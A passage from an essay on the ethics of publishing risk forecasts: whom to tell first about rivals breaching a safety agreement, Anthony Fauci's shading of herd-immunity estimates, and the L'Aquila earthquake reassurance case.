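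Showing a report of a software flaw to the software's maker first works because the maker can fix the flaw alone. A report that several rivals are breaking a safety agreement is different, since none of them can fix the problem alone. Circulating that report only among the rivals would be close to the worst choice, because each would learn that the others were cheating, without the knowledge reaching the voters and legislators who might impose a rule on all of them. If somebody has to see such a report first, it should be a body that can enforce the agreement.

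### Shading a figure for effect

Someone who decides to publish may still be tempted to adjust the number. In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, told the *New York Times* how he had changed his public estimates of herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to shrink. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine, he had said that 70–75% of people would need to be immune. As more became willing, he raised the figure to 80–85%, partly because of new research and partly because he thought people were ready to hear a higher number. He believed the true figure was between 70% and 90%.

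Every figure he gave was within the range he thought possible, so this is a mild case. Critics can still call it manipulation, because he let the public think his estimate reflected only the science when it also reflected public opinion of vaccines. Nobody could correct for that without knowing about it. He could have published the whole range and said separately that he hoped as many people as possible would get vaccinated.

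King and Mertens make a related point about forecasts that people publish to make them come true. These forecasts work only if others believe they are honest. Once everybody knows that the author chose the number for its effect, it becomes a plea or a target rather than a forecast. Publishing a target is fine as long as readers know it is one.

Shading also reduces honest forecasters' influence. If readers come to believe that forecasters double their estimates of danger, they will halve whatever they hear and take an honest warning of a 20% risk to mean 10%. An honest forecaster would then have to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

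Someone who adjusts a figure to influence people also has to know how they will react, and even experts are bad at predicting this. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, behavioural scientists tried to predict how the climate messages would affect Americans. For tree planting, their predictions were no more accurate than assuming that no message would have any effect. A forecaster who exaggerates a danger to make people act may therefore sacrifice accuracy without changing what they do, or may even discourage them from acting.

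Reassurance can be as manipulative as alarm. In spring 2009, after months of small earthquakes around L'Aquila, Italy, a national civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said on television that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept this reasoning. A week later, a large earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the victims said their families used to go outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because of the official reassurances.

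In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced his sentence. The prosecution was about the reassurance, since nobody could have predicted the earthquake. But one of the forecasters whom Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed remembered the case as Italy jailing forecasters for failing to predict an earthquake. Saying on television that nobody could predict the earthquake would have been accurate, and would have given people no reason to change their habit of going outside.
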